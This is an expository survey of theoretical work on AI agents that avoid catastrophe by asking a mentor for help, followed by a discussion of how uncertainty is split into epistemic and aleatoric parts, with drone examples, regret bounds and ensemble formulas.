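A mentor can provide more than a single safe action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees a situation $x_t$ in each round and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of surviving the whole run. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

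$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The goal is for the expected total extra risk, $R_T$, to go to zero as $T$ grows. This is much stricter than an ordinary regret bound, which only requires the average extra risk per round to go to zero.

Each payoff in this model is a probability, so the risk within a round is aleatoric. The agent doesn't know the payoff function, and that uncertainty is epistemic. It never observes a payoff, because surviving a round doesn't reveal how dangerous the round was. Plaut and colleagues put no prior on the payoff function. Their guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies an assumption about similar situations.

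A risk that the mentor also faces doesn't count as regret. If gusts give even the mentor a 0.1% chance of losing the drone on each flight, the drone has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 flights. An agent that does equally well has zero regret and a 63% chance of crashing. The risk from a magnetic field that neither of them knows about doesn't count as regret either.

Average regret depends less on the modeller when the benchmark is a mentor. In the two-button panel, a mentor who saw the coin land gets 1, and an agent that guesses gets 1/2 on average. The average regret is 1/2 whether the modeller describes the coin as ignorance or as chance, because the mentor's knowledge doesn't depend on how anyone writes the hypotheses.

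The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In other words, doing in situation $x$ what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $x$. Suppose the mentor passed a mast on the left in a wind of 10 km/h, and $L$ is 0.01 per km/h. Passing on the left in a wind of 11 km/h is then at most one percentage point riskier than what the mentor would do in that wind.

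Local generalization alone isn't enough. Suppose situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other adds a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle, with an average of 0.0025% if $L=1$. The safe action in one section tells the agent nothing about the next. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 80,000, although the mentor is never at risk.

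In this case, one question in each section would be enough, but the adversary can use more sections in a longer run. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's rate of asking goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. The number of sections has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because with one section per round, each wrong guess would lower the chance of survival so little that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability of at least about 0.61.

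### An algorithm whose total risk vanishes

The adversary's example requires a mentor whose policy switches back and forth thousands of times. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. An example is the class of rules of the form "turn back if the wind is above some speed", provided the wind speeds aren't too concentrated around particular values. Their algorithm works as follows:

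1. It gives a weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the class, and draws one at random according to these weights.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. It checks whether it has a record of the mentor taking the proposed action in a nearby situation. If not, it asks.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

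The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the check on nearby situations limits how much risk each departure adds. If one number describes the situation, the agent makes about $T^{1/3}$ mistakes in $T$ rounds, and each adds about $T^{-2/3}$ to the risk, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 100 mistakes and a total added risk of 1% in a million rounds, or 1,000 mistakes and 0.1% in a billion. The agent asks the mentor in about 10% of rounds in the first case and 3% in the second.

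A longer run is safer because the designer has to choose the settings for a particular $T$, and an agent configured for a longer run requires closer matches before it acts alone. Risk still accumulates within any one run.

### Earning reward as well

Most jobs require more than avoiding catastrophe. A drone, for example, also has to deliver parcels. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. They measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps adding regret for the rest of the run.

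The proof has three steps, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. It starts with an ordinary algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer every time. If this algorithm makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ rounds, a version that asks in a random $k$ of $T$ rounds on average makes at most $(T/k)R(k)$ mistakes.
2. It adds the check for familiarity. The agent now asks whenever it has no record of the mentor taking the proposed action within a distance $\varepsilon$. Each remaining mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk.
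3. It shows that any algorithm whose total added risk is small in this sense also earns almost as much as the mentor.

The last step works because the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every suitable payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoff functions that represent the chance of moving to particular states. If the agent's total added risk is small for all of these, it visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. The regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the bound on added risk. For example, a bound of 1% over a million steps limits the regret to about 10,000, or 0.01 per step.

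If $n$ numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

This is always sublinear, but only barely when $n$ is large, because the agent needs examples from all over an $n$-dimensional space. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average regret per step shrinks at the same rate.

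| Numbers describing a state | Run of a million steps | Run of a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 20 | 72% | 52% |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Finding the finite list of policies takes a lot of computation, and the agent must observe its state fully and measure distances perfectly. The agent also learns only by asking the mentor. A person who gets serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food, but the model doesn't include learning from bad experiences that the agent survives. Starting with a record of the mentor's past behavior could greatly reduce the number of questions.

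### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that copies its mentor's policy also copies the mentor's flaws. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent can approach the best possible reward if, in every state, its mentor never enters a trap and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. If no action is a trap, even a mentor who picks actions at random meets these conditions for a small enough $\varepsilon$.

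The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behavior. Since the mentor never enters a trap, a single demonstration proves that an action is safe in that state. The agent can also learn from what the mentor doesn't do. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and some action is the only optimal one under a hypothesis, the chance of not seeing it in 50 demonstrations is at most about 0.5% under that hypothesis.

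Kosoy's algorithm uses posterior sampling, but before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If not, it lets the mentor act. It also drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, since otherwise a very improbable hypothesis could force it to keep deferring to the mentor. This creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

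The regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of times the mentor has to act is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The constants are large, though. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 10 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and a nonfatal mistake loses about 9 units of reward. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 460 million steps.

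The partition into hypotheses determines what a qualified mentor must know. If the hypotheses are "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", the mentor must take B if it is safe and A if it isn't. The agent then learns which hypothesis is true from one demonstration. If the only hypothesis is that B has a 10% chance of ruin, a qualified mentor always takes B, and an agent that learns from this mentor runs the same risk.

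### Respecting precedent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop the assumptions of finitely many states and hypotheses. Their agent has a prior over a countable class of environments, which can be broad enough to include every computable one. At each step, it takes the most probable environments until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It also samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. If this exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor acts instead.

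The agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, and in the long run the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be any such event that is simple enough for the agent's hypotheses to detect, even if the designers can't describe it. The agent's class then includes a "doomsday" hypothesis that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can separate this hypothesis from the truth while $E$ hasn't happened. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent probably keeps considering it, so it either avoids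 causing $E$ or lets the mentor act. If the doomsday hypothesis has prior weight $w_E$, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

For a weight of one in a million and a 99% guarantee, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999999.

This deliberately uses Bayesian paranoia, but the agent can stop avoiding $E$ once the mentor has caused it and nothing bad has happened. The protection depends on treating the doubt as epistemic uncertainty about which environment is the true one. Suppose the modeller instead merges the true environment and its doomsday version into one hypothesis, in which $E$ has a 1% chance of ending all rewards. Causing $E$ then lowers the plan's value by only 1%, so the agent may do it for a slightly larger gain.

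An event here is a history that ends in an action, so the theorem limits the agent's actions but not the chance outcomes that follow. If the mentor has flown under a power line, doing so is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent doing it too, even if gusts make it risky.

Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent curious enough to succeed in every environment destroys or incapacitates itself. They also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects to learn more. Its performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while its probability of asking goes to zero. In a simple test with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and agents designed to succeed in every environment.

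The four main results differ in what they require and what they guarantee:

| Source | Required of the mentor | Required of the agent's model | Guarantee in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A fixed policy | A simple class that contains the mentor's policy, and a measure of similarity | Total risk no higher than the mentor's |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | A fixed policy | The same | Average reward at least as high as the mentor's |
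| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list that contains the true hypothesis | The best possible average reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | A policy within a countable class | A countable class that contains the true environment | Value at least as high as the mentor's; with $\beta$ near 1, unprecedented events are also unlikely |

### Letting safe actions reveal others

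Sometimes an agent needs outside help only at the beginning. Kosoy proposed the "expanding safety envelope", in which each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state. The list includes at least one long-run optimal action for every state. The agent chooses at random among actions that are safe under all its hypotheses. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, so it can be certain that more actions are safe, and it repeats the process with the longer list.

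Suppose a drone's battery may be good or bad and its motor strong or weak. Flying around the yard is always safe, the river route is safe if the battery is good, and the mountain pass also requires a strong motor. Yard flights show how fast the battery drains. If the battery is good, the drone can use the river route, where a headwind shows how strong the motor is. The drone can therefore learn whether the pass is safe before flying it.

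The method works when the unknown facts that make an action dangerous also affect what the agent observes while acting safely. It fails on the two-button panel, where no action is safe under both hypotheses. It also can't reduce a known risk of gusts, because yard flights add no information about it.

A designer can efficiently check whether the method will find enough safe actions for a given prior, whereas checking whether any method can learn a prior with traps is NP-hard. Kosoy left open what regret bounds the method allows and how to find the most probable set of hypotheses for which it works. Kosoy also suggested applying the method to quasi-traps, which are serious but reversible mistakes.

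### If the mentor is wrong or the situation only looks familiar

A guarantee that an agent will match its mentor provides little safety if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application. Their agent copies the mentor's actions, so it doesn't need the mentor to explain a danger or even notice it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who only watches and intervenes has a harder task, because people may never happen to take a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, yet fail to recognize when an agent begins one.

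Kosoy's agent is more vulnerable to a mentor's mistakes, because it treats every demonstration as proof of safety. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of ruin, and the mentor takes it once by mistake without ruin. A mentor who met Kosoy's conditions would never take an action with that risk, so the agent rules out the true hypothesis. In earlier work, Kosoy allowed the mentor a small chance of entering a trap, but that chance had to go to zero as the horizon grew, which isn't the case for a person whose error rate stays the same.

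A similarity measure can also be misleading. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would rate very different cases as similar. A large enough $L$ could allow for a steep change, but the bound grows in proportion to $L$. For two situations 0.001 apart, $L$ is at least 10 if the safety of the mentor's action differs by one percentage point, and at least 1,000 if it differs by 100 points.

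Some such assumption is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, however familiar the situation looked, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm with a vanishing rate of questions to the mentor can guarantee a mistake-free record, even for simple classes of policies.

Experiments suggest that agents still have difficulty deciding when to ask for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had mastered one set of tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones. At each step, the agent could act or accept a penalty to hand control to an expert it had never worked with in training. To choose a rule for asking, the researchers simulated the test in advance, with the trained agent as the expert and a weaker version of it as the novice. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments,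 using more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a rule trained with access to the expert and the new tasks. The tests measured lost reward and the penalty for getting help, not permanent harm.

The Bayesian guarantees also require the true hypothesis to be in the prior. Cohen and Hutter make this easier to satisfy by allowing a very broad class, but this makes their agent impossible to run in practice. Their worst-case reasoning resembles infra-Bayesianism, but they use it to deal with traps, not to handle a missing true hypothesis. The guarantees in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues need no prior over environments, but they do require the mentor's policy to be in a known class. This assumption can fail if the mentor notices something the agent can't. For example, if a mentor grounds the drone because of a burning smell that the agent can't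 detect, the agent sees two identical situations with different answers, and no policy in the class can fit both.

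## The case that the split depends on the model

If a mentor sometimes grounds a drone because of smoke the drone cannot detect, a designer who has only the drone's observations would probably model the mentor's choice as random. With a smoke sensor, the drone could predict the choice. The mentor behaves the same way in both cases, so the apparent randomness came from information the drone lacked.

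Critics of the distinction think that most chance depends on the model in this way. They often mix the claim that the distinction is arbitrary, because the modeller decides what counts as chance, with the claim that existing methods are bad at estimating how much of each kind of uncertainty there is. Either claim could be true without the other. Even a perfect estimate would depend on the modeller's choices, and the failure of existing methods does not show that there is nothing to estimate.

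### Where the modeller stops refining

A simple model of a rolled die gives each face a probability of 1/6 and treats the roll as chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that the roll is random only relative to models that ignore the details of the die's motion. A model that tracks the die's speed, spin and angle could predict the face, and any remaining uncertainty would come from not knowing those quantities exactly. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring an extra feature of each case can reduce noise that adding more cases cannot. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, concludes that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a decision about where to stop refining the model, not a property of the world.

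Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition also depends on the modeller, but they still find the labels useful within a given model. Modellers can use them to identify which uncertainties more work could reduce and where failures might share an unknown cause.

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, and the answer depends on the country. No amount of training would reveal which country the user has in mind, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask the user, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. If the chatbot decides not to ask, the uncertainty is aleatoric again until the chatbot finds another question to ask.

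New information can also turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without reducing the total. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be calm or stormy, and a switch in the hangar is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the weather, so looking at it would not help the operator predict a storm. Then a forecaster who knows both the switch's position and tomorrow's weather truthfully tells the operator that the switch is up if tomorrow will be stormy and down if it will be calm. The operator still gives a storm a 50% chance, but could now settle the question by looking at the switch. Young (2026) gives an abstract version of this example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

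The National Academies panel on earthquake hazard explains that the modeller's choice can affect decisions. An analyst can model earthquakes near a site in the eastern United States as random events, or as the product of faults whose number, position and size are uncertain. Both models give about the same average hazard because geologists know little about those faults, but the fault model attributes much more of the uncertainty to ignorance.

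Suppose the first model gives a building a 1% chance of damage. In the second, the building has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and its chance of damage is 10% with the fault and 0 without it. The average is again 1%, but the median is now 0 and the 95th percentile is 10%. An owner who reinforces buildings when the median risk is above 0.5% would reinforce this one only under the first model, while an owner who does so when the 95th percentile is above 5% would reinforce it only under the second. The panel therefore warns that any decision based on percentiles depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model. PNNL describes a view among risk analysts that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it doesn't affect a study's lessons for decision-makers, but here the label affects whether an owner reinforces the building.

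The average hazard is not always enough either. The panel cites a 1995 study by Veneziano, which found that decisions should depend on the average alone if it will stay the same for the project's lifetime. If new research may change it, the owner should allow for that, because retrofitting a finished building costs far more than the owner would gain if the estimate fell. The decision should therefore reflect how much of the uncertainty researchers will resolve in that time, not how much of it the analyst calls epistemic today.

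The argument has a limit. Haußmann and colleagues note that in standard quantum mechanics, no richer model can predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Li and colleagues also maintain that the two kinds of uncertainty have different sources and fundamentally different meanings. But a richer model could better predict most of a drone's hazards, such as gusts and failing motors.

### Reducible by which data?

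Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the part that more data would reduce, but this doesn't specify which data. In a version of Young's main example, the drone has flown only by the road, where each parcel has a 50% chance of being on time. Parcels sent by the river are either always on time or always late, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Road flights carry no information about the river, so even after a million of them, the drone has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether its first river parcel will be on time. All of this uncertainty is epistemic, since someone who knew which possibility was true would have none, and a single river flight would remove it.

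Young uses this kind of case to prove that two common views of epistemic uncertainty cannot always both be right. One view defines it as the part of uncertainty that more training data removes, and the other defines it as the mutual information between the unknown fact and the outcome.

Young solves this by dividing uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only data from another source would reduce. Suppose river flights are on time on either 90% or 10% of days. The drone's ignorance then accounts for 0.53 bits of its uncertainty about the next river flight, and road flights never reduce this. By Young's bounds, ten river flights would reduce it to less than 0.01 bits on average. If only one flight in 1,000 goes by the river, at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits will remain after 780 flights.

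If the drone's only other way to get data is to fly into a magnetic field that might destroy it, its epistemic uncertainty is as hard to remove safely as aleatoric uncertainty would be.

### Two words for seven quantities

Suppose a drone is about to start flying in summer, when 10% of parcels are late, and its operator will later test its predictions in winter, when 40% are late. At first, the drone considers every possible rate of late parcels equally plausible. The table shows seven quantities that, as Bickford Smith and colleagues found, researchers have associated with the two words:

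| Label | Quantity | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Randomness of the summer flights, from which the drone learns | 0.47 |
| Aleatoric | Randomness of the winter flights, on which the operator tests it | 0.97 |
| Aleatoric | Uncertainty left in its prediction after unlimited summer flights | 0.47 |
| Aleatoric | Average randomness over all the rates it now considers plausible | 0.72 |
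| Epistemic | Entropy of its belief about the rate | 0 |
| Epistemic | Fall in its uncertainty after unlimited summer flights | 0.53 |
| Epistemic | Information about the rate that it expects from the next flight | 0.28 |

The entropy of the belief is 0 even though the drone has no information about the rate, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the units it is measured in.

The most common formula for epistemic uncertainty gives the 0.28 bits in the last row. This number is an estimate, averaged over the drone's beliefs, of how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty, though researchers have treated it as the actual reduction. The actual reduction is 0.53 bits if 10% of parcels are late, and zero if half are. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the estimate can be far off when there is little data, even in very simple models. In their tests, it was a better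 guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. They suggest this is why it is still useful for choosing which data to collect.

Their alternative starts from a decision. If $\ell(a,z)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the truth is $z$, the uncertainty in a belief $p$ is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under it:

$$h[p]=\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

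This gives the variance if the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The reducible part is the amount by which $h$ is expected to fall with unlimited further data, so it depends on the loss, the learning method and how the agent gathers data.

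Suppose the drone loses 1 for each late parcel. Deliveries by road are on time on half of days, and deliveries by river are on time on either 90% or 30% of days, with equal probability. The river has the lower expected loss, 0.4 against 0.5 for the road, so the uncertainty is 0.4. If the drone learns that the river is good, the uncertainty falls to 0.1. If it learns that the river is bad, it takes the road and the uncertainty rises to 0.5. The average afterwards is 0.3, so the drone expects to reduce its uncertainty by 0.1. This reducible part equals its minimum Bayesian regret for a single day. If the drone will only ever fly by the road, the reducible part is zero.

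### The entropy formula and its critics

Most machine-learning researchers who want separate numbers for the two kinds of uncertainty train an ensemble of models. If the $N$ models predict $p_1,\dots,p_N$, with average $\bar p$, the standard formula is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $H$ is entropy. The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which measures how much the models disagree. Here are three ensembles with two members each, all with an average predicted crash probability of 0.5:

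| Predicted crash probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Kirchhof and colleagues use a case like the last row to show how much researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. By the formula, an agent that has narrowed the crash probability to either 0 or 1 has the maximum epistemic uncertainty. But Wimmer and colleagues' 2023 axioms require epistemic uncertainty to fall as the set of plausible models shrinks, so by those axioms this agent has almost none. The axioms give the maximum to an agent that considers every probability equally plausible, which has only 0.28 bits by the formula. The formula measures how far the plausible models disagree about the outcome, while the axioms are about how many plausible models are left. A third group of researchers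 instead measures how far a case is from the training data.

The aleatoric term is disputed too. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curve could. Kirchhof and colleagues count seven schools of thought. They want to keep the terms but ask researchers to define them and say what an estimate is for.

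### Estimates that move together

Kirchhof and colleagues also collect evidence that the two estimates are hard to separate in practice. They cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The two kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task, and at predicting where human labellers would disagree, which is supposed to be an aleatoric one. An operator who sees only these estimates would learn little from one that the other had not already shown, although the underlying quantities could still be different.

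Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that part of the link is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose one of two models is certain that there will be no crash, and the other gives a crash probability $s$. Then

$$\text{aleatoric}=\tfrac12H(s),\qquad \text{epistemic}=H(s/2)-\tfrac12H(s).$$

Christensen and colleagues prove that when there are two possible outcomes, a pair of predictions has the smallest aleatoric part for its total if one of the predictions is certain. For a two-member ensemble, the epistemic part can therefore exceed half the total only if the average crash probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

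The limit is especially restrictive for rare hazards. The operator's 1% doubt about the magnetic field, for example, is entirely epistemic, because the field destroys either every drone or none. But an ensemble with an average crash probability of 1% can't express this unless it has many members:

| Members | Largest possible epistemic share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 100% |

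With 100 members, one member can be certain of a crash while the other 99 predict none. With fewer members, one that was certain of a crash would raise the average above 1%. In general, the restriction applies only where the aleatoric part is at most $1/N$ bits. Christensen and colleagues have proved the exact boundary for two outcomes. For more than two, the boundary is a conjecture that fits their simulations.

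They also trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. As the models grew, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share. The larger models were also more accurate and better at recognizing unfamiliar images, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. But earlier studies found that epistemic estimates can shrink with model size even when there is little training data. One proposed explanation is that a large network already averages many possible answers internally, so separately trained networks agree.

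Young proves that the networks in an ensemble can agree fully while epistemic uncertainty remains. Suppose every network has learned the best available prediction for an unknown river route, a 50% chance of being on time. The networks agree, so the formula gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even if one flight would resolve the uncertainty. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell by a factor of about 1,000 while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same. When networks instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement can reflect their random initialization, on a scale that the designer sets.

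### Evidence that the two can be told apart

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier, CREDENCE, that estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from different sources. CREDENCE first predicts features, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to classify the text. Five predictors estimate each feature, and their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate component estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning to predict how often human annotators disagree.

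On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.287 with the classifier's errors, compared with 0.189 for a similar ensemble. With the same version of the classifier, both correlations were lower on texts labelled with 28 emotions, at 0.198 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.071 for the epistemic estimate.

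Mukherjee and colleagues also recommend different responses to the two kinds of uncertainty. The classifier was right about only 57% of the restaurant reviews with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty, such as one that clearly praised the food and criticized the service. They suggest collecting more training data for such cases. The classifier was right about 86% of the reviews with low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty, such as one that just said "Disappointing." They suggest sending these to a person, because readers may reasonably disagree about them.

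This is good evidence that model error and human disagreement are different things, and that a system can track both if it has data on both, but it doesn't show that an ensemble can separate them on its own. When the researchers removed the component trained on annotators' disagreement, the correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.356. A version trained without the disagreement labels reached 0.523.

The result also does not show that the aleatoric part is irreducible, because someone with more information could resolve ambiguity that the classifier could not resolve from the text. In a test on another set of texts, replacing the five features with the highest aleatoric uncertainty by their correct labels raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

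### Deriving the split from a loss

There is also a theoretical defence of the formulas. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that nobody has to choose a measure of uncertainty by debating axioms, because the measures follow from other modelling decisions. They start from a strictly proper loss, one for which an agent minimizes its expected loss only by reporting its true belief. For each plausible model, they let the model generate outcomes and calculate the expected loss of the true probabilities on them. They then average over the models and prove that the result has three parts:

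$$\text{expected loss}=\text{bias}+\text{epistemic}+\text{aleatoric}.$$

With the logarithmic loss, the last two terms are those of the entropy formula. With the squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the formula becomes

$$(\bar p-p^*)^2+\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability. The last two terms are the same ones that split the variance of a coin flip into ignorance about the coin's bias and the randomness of the flip. For models that predict 0.2 and 0.8, the epistemic share is 28% with the logarithmic loss and 36% with the squared error. Alamri and colleagues see no contradiction in this, since the two losses measure different things.

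Their result answers the complaint that the formulas are arbitrary, but the split it gives still depends on the model, because the designer has to choose the loss, the set of models and their weights before deriving the formulas.

The bias term could worry an operator most. If every model gives a crash a probability of 0 and the true probability is 1, the epistemic and aleatoric terms are both zero and the whole error is bias. An agent can't calculate this term from its own models, because it depends on the true probability. Fauriat treats uncertainty about whether a model has the right variables and categories as a third kind, and argues that what the model leaves out does not widen its error bars.

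### What each criticism means for a guarantee

If the estimates are poor, a safety theorem can be correct and still not apply to the system someone builds. SOOPER runs this risk because, in practice, its margins of error come from the disagreement among a few networks. The correlated estimates, the shrinking epistemic shares and Young's results on ensembles are all relevant to this problem, but none of them would matter for an agent that could calculate its exact posterior. Larger ensembles and data from outside the usual conditions can help, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a model also needs testing against something external before anyone trusts its predictions.

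Exact estimates would not remove the split's dependence on the model. Two designers who agree that action B has a 10% chance of ruin can correctly prove different minimum regrets for the same agent. One designer's guard can also allow B while the other's blocks it, and the theorems about both guards are correct. Users can't interpret either designer's guarantee without knowing which hypotheses that designer chose, so designers have to state them in the guarantee.

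The National Academies panel suggested a way to show disagreement without relying on the split. Each expert reports an average hazard, and the decision-maker looks at how much these averages vary. Each average already includes both kinds of uncertainty, so it doesn't matter how much of the uncertainty each expert treats as chance.

The examples of the die, the smoke sensor and the chatbot are weaker evidence that the distinction is arbitrary than they seem, because in each one the agent's predictions change when it gets a new observation. Whether a sensor would help the drone predict its mentor is a fact about the drone's situation, which a designer can check by installing the sensor.

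The modeller's choice is arbitrary in a stronger sense when two models give the same probability to everything the agent could ever observe. The agent then cannot find out by experiment which is right, and the modeller would need another criterion to choose between them on principle, such as a symmetry among the observations or a limit on what the agent can compute.

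## Proposals for drawing the line on principle

Philosophers, statisticians and learning theorists have suggested criteria for separating ignorance from chance when no experiment can show which model does so correctly: symmetry among the observations, objective chances in the world, how far one can compress a description of the environment, and what the agent can learn. The two-button panel is a hard test for all of them. Its minimum Bayesian regret is 1/2 if the modeller treats the position of the working button as ignorance and 0 if as chance.

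### Symmetry among the observations

Suppose a forecaster thinks the order of a coin's results carries no information, so that heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite part of it does not change its probability. The flips need not be independent, because a forecaster who sees mostly heads can still come to expect more heads.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any belief about an infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails has the form

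$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta),$$

where $k$ is the number of heads among the $n$ flips. The weights $\mu$ are unique. The forecaster therefore reasons as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias $\theta$ and the flips were independent given $\theta$. The uncertainty about $\theta$ is epistemic and the randomness of the flips given $\theta$ is aleatoric, but nobody had to assume that the coin really has a chance of landing heads.

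*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025) sketches a proof that starts with a finite number of coin flips, $N$. Given the total number of heads, every order is equally likely, so the flips behave like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. If half the flips are heads, the chance that the first two are heads is 1/6 for $N=4$ and 0.247 for $N=100$. As $N$ grows, this chance approaches 1/4, the value for independent flips.

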